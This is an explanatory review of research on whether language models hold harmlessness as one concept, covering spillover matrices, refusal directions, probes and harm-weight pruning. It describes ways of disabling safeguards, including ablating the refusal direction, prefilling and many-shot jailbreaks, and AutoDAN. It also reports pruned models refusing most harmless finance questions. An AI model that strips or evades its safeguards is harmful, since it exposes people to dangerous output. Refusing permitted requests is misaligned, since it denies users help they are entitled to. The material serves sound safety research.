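# Using spillover between harm categories to test whether harmlessness is one learned concept

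## What spillover between harm categories is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by imitating very large amounts of text, and in doing so they also learn to write harmful things. Developers therefore train them further to decline to help with harms such as weapons, fraud and abuse. They usually organise this work by harm category, a class of harmful request or output such as malware, hate speech or privacy violation. Training a model on one category, or altering its internals to target one, often changes its behaviour in others too, and this side effect is called spillover. Spillover can improve behaviour in the other categories (transfer), as when stopping a model from writing malware also makes it write less hate speech, or worsen it (interference).

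Researchers study spillover because it is evidence about what a model has learned. On the one-concept view, the model has a single internal representation or mechanism of harm that every category uses. On the shared-core view, the categories share a common component, but each also has parts of its own that affect behaviour. On the surface-cue view, spillover occurs between categories whose prompts share vocabulary, phrasing or format, and has little to do with harm itself.

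### Harmlessness as a training aim

The word "harmless" entered the field's vocabulary as part of the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless", which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used to define an aligned AI. Under "harmless", the paper says that an AI should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and should take care when its advice is sensitive or has large consequences. It adds that people and cultures differ about what is harmful, and that harmlessness to others will conflict with helpfulness whenever a user wants help with something harmful. This definition doesn't guarantee that an insult, a bomb recipe and careless advice share any one property. It is an open question whether a trained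 model groups them together, as people do when they use one word for all three.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training procedure. Every safety-related prompt has a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy", and every category has a written specification of which outputs are unsafe. In the supervised stage, a model receives the prompt and the specification, reasons about both and answers. A second model judges the answers and discards unsafe ones. The developers then train on the remaining answers with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply it without seeing it. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates answers, automated graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

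Under the older refusal training, the score depended on whether the model correctly refused or complied. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer ($s = 0$) gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar but wider shift from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. This shift complicates measurement because a model can answer a risky question with safe, general information, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Counting refusals can therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same model than counting harmful answers.

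### How taxonomies divide harm

Measuring spillover requires a list of harm categories. A common one comes from CatQA, a test set that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) built in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Its 11 categories are malware, privacy violation, fraud and deception, economic harm, tailored financial advice, physical harm, child abuse, adult content, political campaigning, illegal activity, and a combined category for hate, harassment and violence. Each has five subcategories (for malware: malicious software, trojans, spyware, ransomware and adware) with ten questions apiece, for a total of 550. HEx-PHI, another widely used set, has 330 instructions in essentially the same 11 categories, as *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) lists them, so results from the two sets are roughly comparable category by category.

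These categories are a policy writer's, and they overlap. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. Identity theft is a subcategory of fraud, but the sample question for financial fraud, which belongs to economic harm, is also about identity theft. One of the adult-content examples concerns minors and would fit at least as well under child abuse. The categories also differ greatly in severity, yet a question about homemade nerve gas and a question about tax loopholes each count as one harmful prompt.

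Other taxonomies divide harms differently. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, notes that the field has not fully agreed on how to define the categories, although several leading laboratories now use the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, as a reference. *SafetyFlow* (2025) uses a far finer scheme, with 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories, and some of its categories overlap across dimensions. Some harms may have no clear boundary between them. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that toxicity and social bias cannot always be separated because the underlying concerns are so closely linked.

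Measured spillover depends partly on how harms are divided into categories. If malware is split into spyware and ransomware, an effect that used to count as success within one category now counts as spillover between two. Merging fraud with economic harm removes some of the measured spillover, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Directions, steering, probes and unlearning

Most of the evidence comes from a few techniques. A model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat this list as a point $x$ in a space with thousands of dimensions and look at where harmful and harmless prompts fall in that space.

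The simplest way to ask is a difference of means. Average the activations on a set of harmful prompts, average them on a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The resulting vector is called a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed one for each of 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and found that it controlled whether the model refused. The same subtraction with harmful prompts from one category gives a direction for that category, such as malware or hate speech.

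Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A raw cosine is hard to interpret without a harmless dataset for comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the directions in which several training sets push a model with a common reference direction for misaligned behaviour. Ordinary harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine than deliberately insecure code. A component shared by all the datasets dominated the cosines, and only the differences between datasets were informative about misalignment.

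Steering and ablation test whether a direction $v$ affects behaviour. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it, $x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. When Arditi and colleagues steered with the refusal direction, a model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Ablating the direction made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

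A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for instance $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability that the prompt is harmful. High accuracy shows that the information is present at the probed layer, but not that the model uses it. The information can also be spread across several directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, ablated each probe's direction, and could still train accurate new probes on what was left.

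Unlearning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets, instead of its passing activations. A typical objective is

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where lowering the first term makes chosen outputs less likely, lowering the second preserves other behaviour, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The chosen outputs need not be harmful ones. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) made models unlearn refusals in a single domain, either cybersecurity or safety, and then measured refusals in seven domains.

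### The transfer matrix

That experiment has the shape of a small table, with two rows for the domains that the researchers altered and seven columns for the domains that they tested. A transfer matrix is the general form. Write $h_0(b)$ for the rate of harmful behaviour in category $b$ before any intervention and $h_a(b)$ for the rate after an intervention built from category $a$. The entry in row $a$, column $b$ is the relative change, and the spillover ratio compares it with the effect on the category that the intervention aimed at:

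$$T(a,b) = \frac{h_a(b) - h_0(b)}{h_0(b)}, \qquad S(a,b) = \frac{T(a,b)}{T(a,a)}$$

The rate is often an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, usually with some adversarial rewording, that get a harmful answer. Suppose an intervention built from malware prompts cuts that rate from 60% to 15% on malware and from 40% to 16% on hate speech. The entries are −75% and −60%, and the spillover ratio is 0.8. If the hate-speech rate had instead risen to 48%, its entry would be +20% and the ratio about −0.27, which is interference. The ratio is also positive if an intervention raises both rates, so readers also need to check the signs of the entries.

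A complete matrix for CatQA's 11 categories has 121 cells, 110 of them off the diagonal. Three categories are enough to show what each view predicts. All the figures in the next three tables are invented.

*Illustration: the one-concept view (change in harmful answers, %)*

| Intervention built from | Malware | Privacy | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | −80 | −78 | −82 |
| Privacy | −71 | −70 | −73 |
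| Hate speech | −76 | −74 | −78 |

If there is only one mechanism, it should not matter which category's examples are used to find it. The rows differ a little in strength because some prompt sets capture the mechanism better than others, but the entries within each row are nearly equal. Every spillover ratio lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

*Illustration: the shared-core view (change in harmful answers, %)*

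| Intervention built from | Malware | Privacy | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | −80 | −45 | −40 |
| Privacy | −44 | −78 | −42 |
| Hate speech | −38 | −41 | −75 |

Here an intervention acts on the common component, which helps in every category, and on the parts specific to its own category, which helps only in that category (the diagonal). The off-diagonal ratios range from 0.50 to 0.56, so an intervention on one category partially protects every other category.

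A ratio of 0.5 does not rule out a single concept, because some categories may depend on that concept more heavily than others. If malware answers always fall twice as far as hate-speech answers, whichever of the two categories the intervention targets, the ratio from malware to hate speech is 0.5, the ratio from hate speech to malware is 2, and their product is 1. If the categories instead share a core but also have separate parts, both ratios fall below 1. In the table above, the product for malware and privacy is about 0.3. This comparison requires both halves of the matrix, so an experiment that intervenes on only one category cannot make it.

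To illustrate the surface-cue view, suppose the malware and privacy prompts are all how-to questions about computers, while the hate-speech prompts are all requests for a social-media post.

*Illustration: the surface-cue view (change in harmful answers, %)*

| Intervention built from | Malware | Privacy | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | −80 | −72 | −6 |
| Privacy | −70 | −78 | −4 |
| Hate speech | −5 | −7 | −75 |

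The ratio is about 0.9 between the two computing categories and below 0.1 elsewhere. A supporter of the shared-core view could also explain this table by arguing that malware and privacy violation are related in meaning, since both involve intrusion. Rewording the prompts would show whether wording or meaning drives the effect. If wording does, rewriting the hate-speech prompts as how-to questions about computers should raise the ratios that are now below 0.1, and harmless how-to questions about computers should also start to draw refusals or poor answers.

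### Why a full matrix does not prove a shared concept

The surface-cue view predicts a patchy matrix only when the categories differ in wording. When all the prompts share one style, it predicts a full matrix, just as the one-concept view does. This is a realistic concern because all 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print for CatQA, on topics from ransomware to retirement planning, begin with "How can I".

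*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case where transfer came at least partly from a shared surface feature. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. A direction fitted to one style of injection detected another, unseen style with 0.96 accuracy, but it also flagged 98% of control cases in which the same wrapper text carried a harmless goal. It had mostly picked up the presence of a planted instruction. With the wrapper held fixed, malicious and harmless goals could still be separated with an average score of 0.97 across a range of layers, and 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects. The strong transfer was therefore compatible with a large surface component and a smaller one that reflected harm, and the transfer score could not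 show the proportions.

Shared wording is not the only thing that can fill a matrix. Five other problems come up repeatedly, and each has a known control.

Plain damage to the model is the crudest of them. A model that can no longer write coherent text cannot write usable malware or hate speech, so every cell shows a large fall. The control is to run the altered model on benign tasks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) delete selected weights from models, then test mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. For comparison, they also delete the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size. General benchmarks can miss local damage, so it is worth including harmless questions on topics close to the harm, such as ordinary network administration alongside malware.

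Some prompts belong to two categories. A request for malware that steals personal data is about both malware and privacy. If it is in the malware set, an intervention built from that set also targets privacy directly, so part of the apparent spillover to privacy is a direct effect. To avoid this, Orgad and colleagues use a judge model to label every example with all the categories that apply. For each pair of categories, they keep only examples that belong to the first and not the second, and they check the result by hand. They clean the test prompts in the same way. These exclusions shrink the datasets, and they run a comparison only if at least 50 examples remain. In a taxonomy whose categories overlap as much as CatQA's, closely related pairs such as fraud and economic harm will lose the most examples.

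Baselines also differ between categories, so the transfer matrix uses relative change. If harmful answers fall from 60% to 30% on malware and from 10% to 5% on hate speech, both rates have halved, but the drops are 30 and 5 percentage points, which makes the spillover look small. Relative change is unstable at low rates, however. If a model gives 2 harmful answers to 100 hate-speech prompts, one answer more or fewer moves the entry by 50 percentage points, and at a baseline of zero the entry is undefined. One remedy is to test with jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's refusals, which raise the baseline enough for a fall to be visible.

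The comparison set causes a subtler problem, and a little geometry shows how large it can be. Suppose that, measured from some common centre, the average malware prompt lies one unit away along one axis and the average hate-speech prompt one unit away along a second, perpendicular axis. The two have nothing in common. Now compute both directions by subtracting the same set of benign prompts, which lies $g$ units away along a third axis. Each direction contains the same offset, and their cosine similarity is

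$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{g^2}{1 + g^2}$$

That is 0.5 when $g = 1$ and 0.8 when $g = 2$. Two unrelated categories look closely related because the researcher compared both with the same distant baseline. Shah and colleagues used one set of ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the safe baseline for all 55 of their probes. They found that a single dimension captured at least 95% of the variation among the probe directions in nearly every layer. Some of that agreement may reflect a general sense of harm and some the contrast between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions, but their design cannot separate the two.

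Differences in punctuation can confound a measure of harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The study measured its "harm direction" at the last token of the instruction, and in 71 of 75 training runs the identity of that token explained how prompts scored on the direction. The study stopped using the direction as a comparison.

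The control is a set of matched pairs, in which each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and sentence form. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, pair a plan for a hidden indoor cannabis operation with the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Good pairs take effort to make, and practice varies even within a single paper. *SafeSteer* (2025) had GPT-4 write a harmless question on the same topic for each CatQA question it used, but compared all the harm categories in a second dataset, BeaverTails, with one common pool of safe prompts. A common pool can still show that categories differ, because if their directions diverge after the same benign average is subtracted, the divergence must come from the harmful prompts. However, it inflates evidence that the categories are similar.

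Finally, the categories may share only an output habit. Safety training teaches a model to refuse in all of them, often with the same phrases, so an intervention that makes refusal more likely will reduce harmful answers across the whole matrix, regardless of how the model represents harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, some unrelated to safety, such as declining a request too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along almost any of them raised refusals on harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts.

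A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so counting harmful answers instead of refusals cannot show whether it judges requests to be harmful. That requires a separate test, such as the reply-inversion task that Zhao, Huang and colleagues introduced in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They show the model an instruction and ask it to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since a model that judges the instruction harmful has to answer with a word of agreement, while a model that only leans towards refusing will tend to say "No". On harmless instructions, steering the model along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Researchers could add this question to each cell of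 a transfer matrix to see whether the judgement spread along with the refusals.

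## The case that harmlessness is one concept

Safety training covers malware, hate speech, privacy violations and many other harms together, and teaches much the same behaviour for each. A model that represented every harm separately would have to learn that behaviour many times. A model with a single internal representation of "harmful" that every category activates would have less to learn, and would also be better able to handle harms that its training left out.

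In a research talk, Orgad (2026) turned this intuition into a testable claim. If a model represents harmfulness as a coherent concept rather than a set of surface patterns, it should have specialised weights for harm that are separable from its benign abilities and shared across different domains. Instructions for building a weapon look different from malware code, so a model that treats them alike is presumably responding to their harmfulness. This leads to the risky prediction that removing what a model uses to write malware should also remove its ability to write hate speech.

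### The single refusal direction

The idea gained support in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found that one vector per model, the "refusal direction", was enough to switch refusal on or off. Their harmful instructions came from four datasets that mix many kinds of harm. They also edited the weights to remove this direction permanently. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 9.5% to 84.3%.

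The direction's meaning is less clear. A model steered into refusing to discuss yoga wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", which suggests that the direction represents some notion of harm. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. They selected it for its effect on refusal, so a model with eleven separate harm detectors that all triggered one refusal mechanism would have given the same result. Joad and colleagues have since found distinct refusal directions, which casts doubt on even the single mechanism.

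### Finding the weights that produce harm

The best evidence for the one-concept view comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, an ICML paper by Orgad and colleagues. The study uses pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero, to look for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, rather than the weights that make it refuse.

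The researchers begin with 412 harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench. They strip the model of its refusals and record the harmful answers that it then writes. For each answer they compute the loss $L = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Every weight $W$ then gets an importance score, averaged over all the answers:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

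Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by $-W \cdot \partial L / \partial W$, which is $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −3 has a score $I(W)$ of −0.06, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.06 and make the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +3, the score would be +0.06 and deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely.

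Pruning methods usually take the absolute value of this score, which treats both weights as equally important. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign and delete only weights with strongly negative scores, the ones that help produce harm. Deleting weights with the opposite sign made the model more harmful, and they used this to remove refusals.

Many of the weights that help to write a malware tutorial also help to write any tutorial. To protect those, the researchers compute a second score on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Here they do take the absolute value, because a weight that strongly affects benign answers in either direction is worth keeping. The weights to delete are

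$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) - S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

that is, the top fraction $q$ on the harm score, minus any that are also in the top fraction $p$ on the benign score.

Roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's parameters remain. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower figure is $8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000005 = 40{,}000$ weights, and the upper one is 80,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, setting $q$ to 0.004% and $p$ to 0.07% gives about 320,000 candidates for deletion and 5.6 million protected weights. If the subtraction left only 40,000 to 80,000 candidates, then benign tasks also relied heavily on at least three quarters of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers. This would mean that the model writes harmful text mostly with weights it also uses for ordinary writing, plus a small set that it uses for little else.

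### What pruning does to harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues measure harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores an answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if it complies and gives specific, relevant information, so a rambling non-refusal scores low. They test the models under jailbreaks because the unaltered models refuse most harmful requests. One jailbreak, prefilling, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

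Under prefilling, pruning cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.55 to 0.04 and that of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 0.17 to zero. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by about four percentage points for each model. The pruned models often responded to jailbroken requests with repetitive refusals or a long string of the letter I. Their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before, so the damage was specific to harmful requests.

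The size of the effect depends on the test. A jailbreak that combines translation with a role-playing instruction lost more than 99% of its effectiveness on all three main models. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, kept more of its effectiveness against Llama. Pruning lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.24 with 256 examples, and raised it slightly with 16.

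The most demanding test removes the model's refusals and then adds prefilling. Pruning could still cut Llama's score by 97% on held-out requests from AdvBench, the dataset used to identify the harm weights. But on HEx-PHI, a separate dataset, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, so much of Llama's ability to produce harm must lie outside the deleted weights.

### From one category to the others

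For the category experiment, Orgad and colleagues identified the harm weights using AdvBench requests from one category, excluding any that also belonged to the category being tested. They tested on HEx-PHI requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. In all three models, pruning the weights identified from any one category substantially reduced harmful output in every other. For example, pruning the weights identified from malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

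The one-concept view predicted this result, and the screening makes it hard to attribute the result to prompts that belong to two categories at once. The result is less decisive against the shared-core view, which also predicts a fall in every cell, but a smaller one off the diagonal. A "substantial" reduction is compatible with either view.

The researchers also compared the sets of weights using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of 40,000 weights that share 20,000 have an index of 20,000/60,000, or about 0.33. In all three models, harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with TriviaQA, where the overlap was close to zero.

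Chance cannot explain the overlap between harms, because two random sets of 40,000 weights drawn from 8 billion would share an average of 0.2 weights. But TriviaQA is a weak baseline, since trivia answers are a few words long and harmful answers are often a page of numbered steps. Some of the weights that the harm categories share may help produce that format. Subtracting the Alpaca weights should remove many of these, though only some Alpaca instructions ask for a guide. The overlap with harmless step-by-step guides, such as guides to lock maintenance, would be a better baseline.

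### Whether any ability could be cut out this way

A sceptic could object that because the method discards every weight that benign tasks need, whatever is left is bound to look separate from benign abilities. Three controls are relevant to this objection.

As one control, Orgad and colleagues deleted randomly chosen weights, matched to the harm weights within every component of every layer. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed, so the effect of deleting 40,000 weights depends on which weights are deleted.

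In another experiment, they left the top-ranked harm weights alone and deleted the next group in the ranking. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when they deleted the top group, and the gap widened under stronger attacks. The ranking is evidently informative below the top group too, so the harm weights are the top of a gradual scale with no sharp cutoff. This fits a mechanism concentrated in those weights better than one confined to them.

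The most direct answer to the objection is a control that applies the same procedure, including the subtraction, to factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights behind the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned at a range of strengths. Factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined together, roughly in a straight line, in all three models. So the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to. But factual recall is about as broad as any ability a model has, and the researchers acknowledge that the method might remove other abilities cleanly. If it could do so for poetry or legal drafting, the clean removal of harmful writing would show only that it is one specialised skill among many.

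### Where the separation comes from

The pruning results suggest that models acquire the idea of harm in later training, though a one-concept theorist could suppose that they pick it up from human writing, which is full of moral judgement. The open model family OLMo-3 is useful here because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training: pretraining on general text, two further stages of text training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones) and reinforcement learning.

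Orgad and colleagues pruned each checkpoint and recorded how far harmfulness could fall before trivia accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. They ran the chat models a second time with refusals removed, to see whether pruning had made the models less able to produce harmful content or only more likely to refuse.

*Largest reduction in harmfulness (%) within that limit, Orgad and colleagues*

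| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 47 | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, mid-training | 55 | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, long-context training | 78 | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82 | 39 |
| OLMo-3-7B, DPO | 98 | 94 |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 99 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95 | 97 |

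After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separation comes from refusals, since removing them lowers the reduction in harmfulness from pruning from 82% to 39%. After DPO, the reduction persists even without refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. With refusals removed and a stricter limit of 5 points on lost trivia accuracy, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first installs a refusal gate and then concentrates harmful generation in a compact set of weights.

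The OLMo sequence cannot show that DPO itself was responsible, because the stages differ in data and length as well as method, and the researchers say a controlled study is needed. The difference between pretrained and chat models is also less uniform than their summary suggests. Under prefilling, the reduction rose from 57% before alignment to 95% after for Llama, but was 97% before and 96% after for Qwen2.5-14B. They attribute this to the Qwen pretraining data, which apparently contained refusals, since the pretrained model already refused or gave warnings on 48% of the requests.

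Harm was also easier to separate from general ability in the larger Qwen2.5 chat models. The two were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with some loss of ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Today's leading models have had far more training than any of these, so the one-concept view should fit them better if the trend continues, but no one has run the pruning experiment on them.

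If training creates the mechanism, the categories may be linked because developers trained the model to refuse all of them. A test on harmless financial questions supports this reading. Orgad and colleagues chose finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as help with insider trading, while most are harmless. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of them, but began with an apology 73% of the time, which it had never done before pruning. If the mechanism tracked only harm, pruning should not have changed how the models responded to these questions. Orgad and colleagues say the mechanism is tightly coupled to content the model has learned to refuse, which is a narrower claim than that the model has a concept of harm.

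### Producing harm and recognising it

If the model had one concept of harm in the everyday sense, damaging that concept should affect its ability to recognise a harmful request and explain what is wrong with it, as well as its ability to carry the request out. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the pruned models to judge whether a request was harmful and to analyse why.

The pruned models mostly refused to discuss the matter on their own. Qwen2.5-14B refused 1% of requests for an explanation before pruning and 99% afterwards, so the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer. The models then showed most of their original understanding. Llama identified harmful requests as harmful 99% of the time before pruning and 100% after, while Qwen fell from 99% to 90%. Explanation quality, on a 1-to-5 scale, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen.

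The paper calls these abilities largely preserved, which is true compared with the collapse in harmful writing. But after pruning, Llama wrongly called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.99 to 0.84.

The sets of weights that the method picks out for producing harm, refusing, explaining harm and recognising harm barely overlap, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. Pruning the refusal weights leaves the model's ability to write harmful answers intact.

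The one-concept view therefore needs to be stated more carefully. The study found weights that span harm categories but mainly serve one function, producing harmful text. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same weights to generate malware and hate speech, but not that it uses a single concept of harm both to judge requests and to fulfil them. This separation is welcome for anyone who wants a model that can moderate harmful content without being able to create it, though it will disappoint those who hoped to find harmlessness itself in the weights.

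### Necessary but not sufficient

A pruning experiment tests necessity. If deleting a set of weights stops the model from writing both malware guides and hate speech, the model needed some of those weights for both. The experiment doesn't show that these weights, together with ordinary language ability, are sufficient to produce every kind of harm. Each kind could also depend on weights of its own.

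The shared-core view also expects a common part that every category needs, so deleting that part does little to show whether malware has further parts of its own. To rule those out, researchers would have to activate the shared weights alone and get harm across the categories, or delete everything specific to malware and find that malware is no easier to suppress than before.

Further results from Orgad and colleagues count against a single, simple switch. They searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning alone would match the effect of pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the model. For harmful writing, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the two larger Qwen models half the layers were not enough. The weights involved in harmful writing are few but scattered, and the researchers accept that this weakens the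 interpretation that pruning cuts one step in a pathway. A later version of the paper drops "Unified" from its title.

The knowledge also survives pruning. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples partly restored its harmful answers, although many looked like a guide but lacked the substance of one. Orgad said in her talk that she had expected this, because she was trying to locate the weights behind a behaviour, not to make the model forget anything.

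The study also proposes that the shared mechanism explains emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad answers in one narrow field.

### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Model activations provide a different kind of support. Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect subcategories of harm, from racial hate to tax planning. The probes' weight vectors should nearly coincide if harmlessness is one concept, but point in many different directions if every harm has its own representation.

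To find out, the researchers stacked the vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank $K$ is the smallest number of axes that accounts for at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \geq \tau$$

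With $\tau$ at 95%, $K$ was 1 in every layer but the second-to-last, and the study calls that single axis the dominant direction.

The researchers then steered the model away from that direction at five layers, rescaling each activation to its original length:

$$x' = \|x\| \, \frac{x - \alpha v}{\|x - \alpha v\|}$$

On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, steering raised the share of safe responses from 89% to as much as 100%, though the strongest settings slightly reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, steering cut the attack success rate from 94% to 50%. Taken at face value, this result is cleaner than the pruning study's because a single vector represents every harm in the taxonomy and also controls behaviour.

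It weakens on inspection, beginning with the rank. An effective rank of 1 leaves room for differences between harms. Suppose that each probe vector has a common part of length 1 and a private part of length $\varepsilon$, with all the private parts perpendicular to the common part and to one another. For $n$ probes, the first axis accounts for

$$\frac{n + \varepsilon^2}{n\,(1 + \varepsilon^2)}$$

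of the total. With 55 probes, this stays above 95% as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.23. Every subcategory could have a private component almost a quarter as long as the shared one, and the study would still report a single dimension.

The common part may not represent harm, either, since it includes whatever distinguishes CatQA questions from the shared Alpaca baseline. Each probe also used only ten harmful prompts. The study's test accuracy of about 90% is based on a tenth of the data, which is two prompts' worth of text per probe.

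Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector, which flags a prompt if any probe does, and tested it on new data consisting of HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell to 65%, even though the mathematics problems look little like harmful requests. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the detector missed many more of the harmful requests.

Many of the words that score highest on the probes also seem unrelated to harm. On a collection of web text, the top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 included "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the", along with "terrorism". Nine of the ten also appear in the list for the data theft probe at layer 19. The two probes clearly share a direction, but it seems more related to news reports than to harm. Other probes gave high scores to a chef's "cooking weapons", a "threat of thunderstorms" and a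 club's "confidential" recipe.

The small differences between the probes did not follow CatQA's 11 categories. When the researchers clustered the vectors, agreement with the categories averaged 0.0003, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. This could support the one-concept view, because related harms such as spyware and ransomware should cluster together if categories had parts of their own. However, with ten prompts per probe, noise would produce the same result.

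The study's ablation experiment is its closest equivalent to the test that the pruned weights passed. If harmful answers depend on the dominant direction, removing it should make them rare. Removing it raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, which is within sampling error, and removing all 55 directions also gave 91%. Shah and colleagues suggest that further dimensions of harm remained in place, which is a reasonable guess but fits poorly with a rank of one.

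Steering can still work on a direction that the model does not depend on, because a large enough push moves the activations somewhere they would not normally go. The study did not compare its steering with an equally strong push in a random direction, and AutoDAN succeeded every time on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with or without steering. The results also conflict with work on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, removed the resulting direction, and got a model that complied with harmful requests. Shah and colleagues trained probes on a similar contrast, and pushing the model away from the direction they found made it safer. The two studies took their directions from different parts of the network and from different tokens, which may account for the opposite effects, but a single direction of harm should not depend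 so heavily on where in the model researchers look for it.

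## The case for a shared core with category-specific parts

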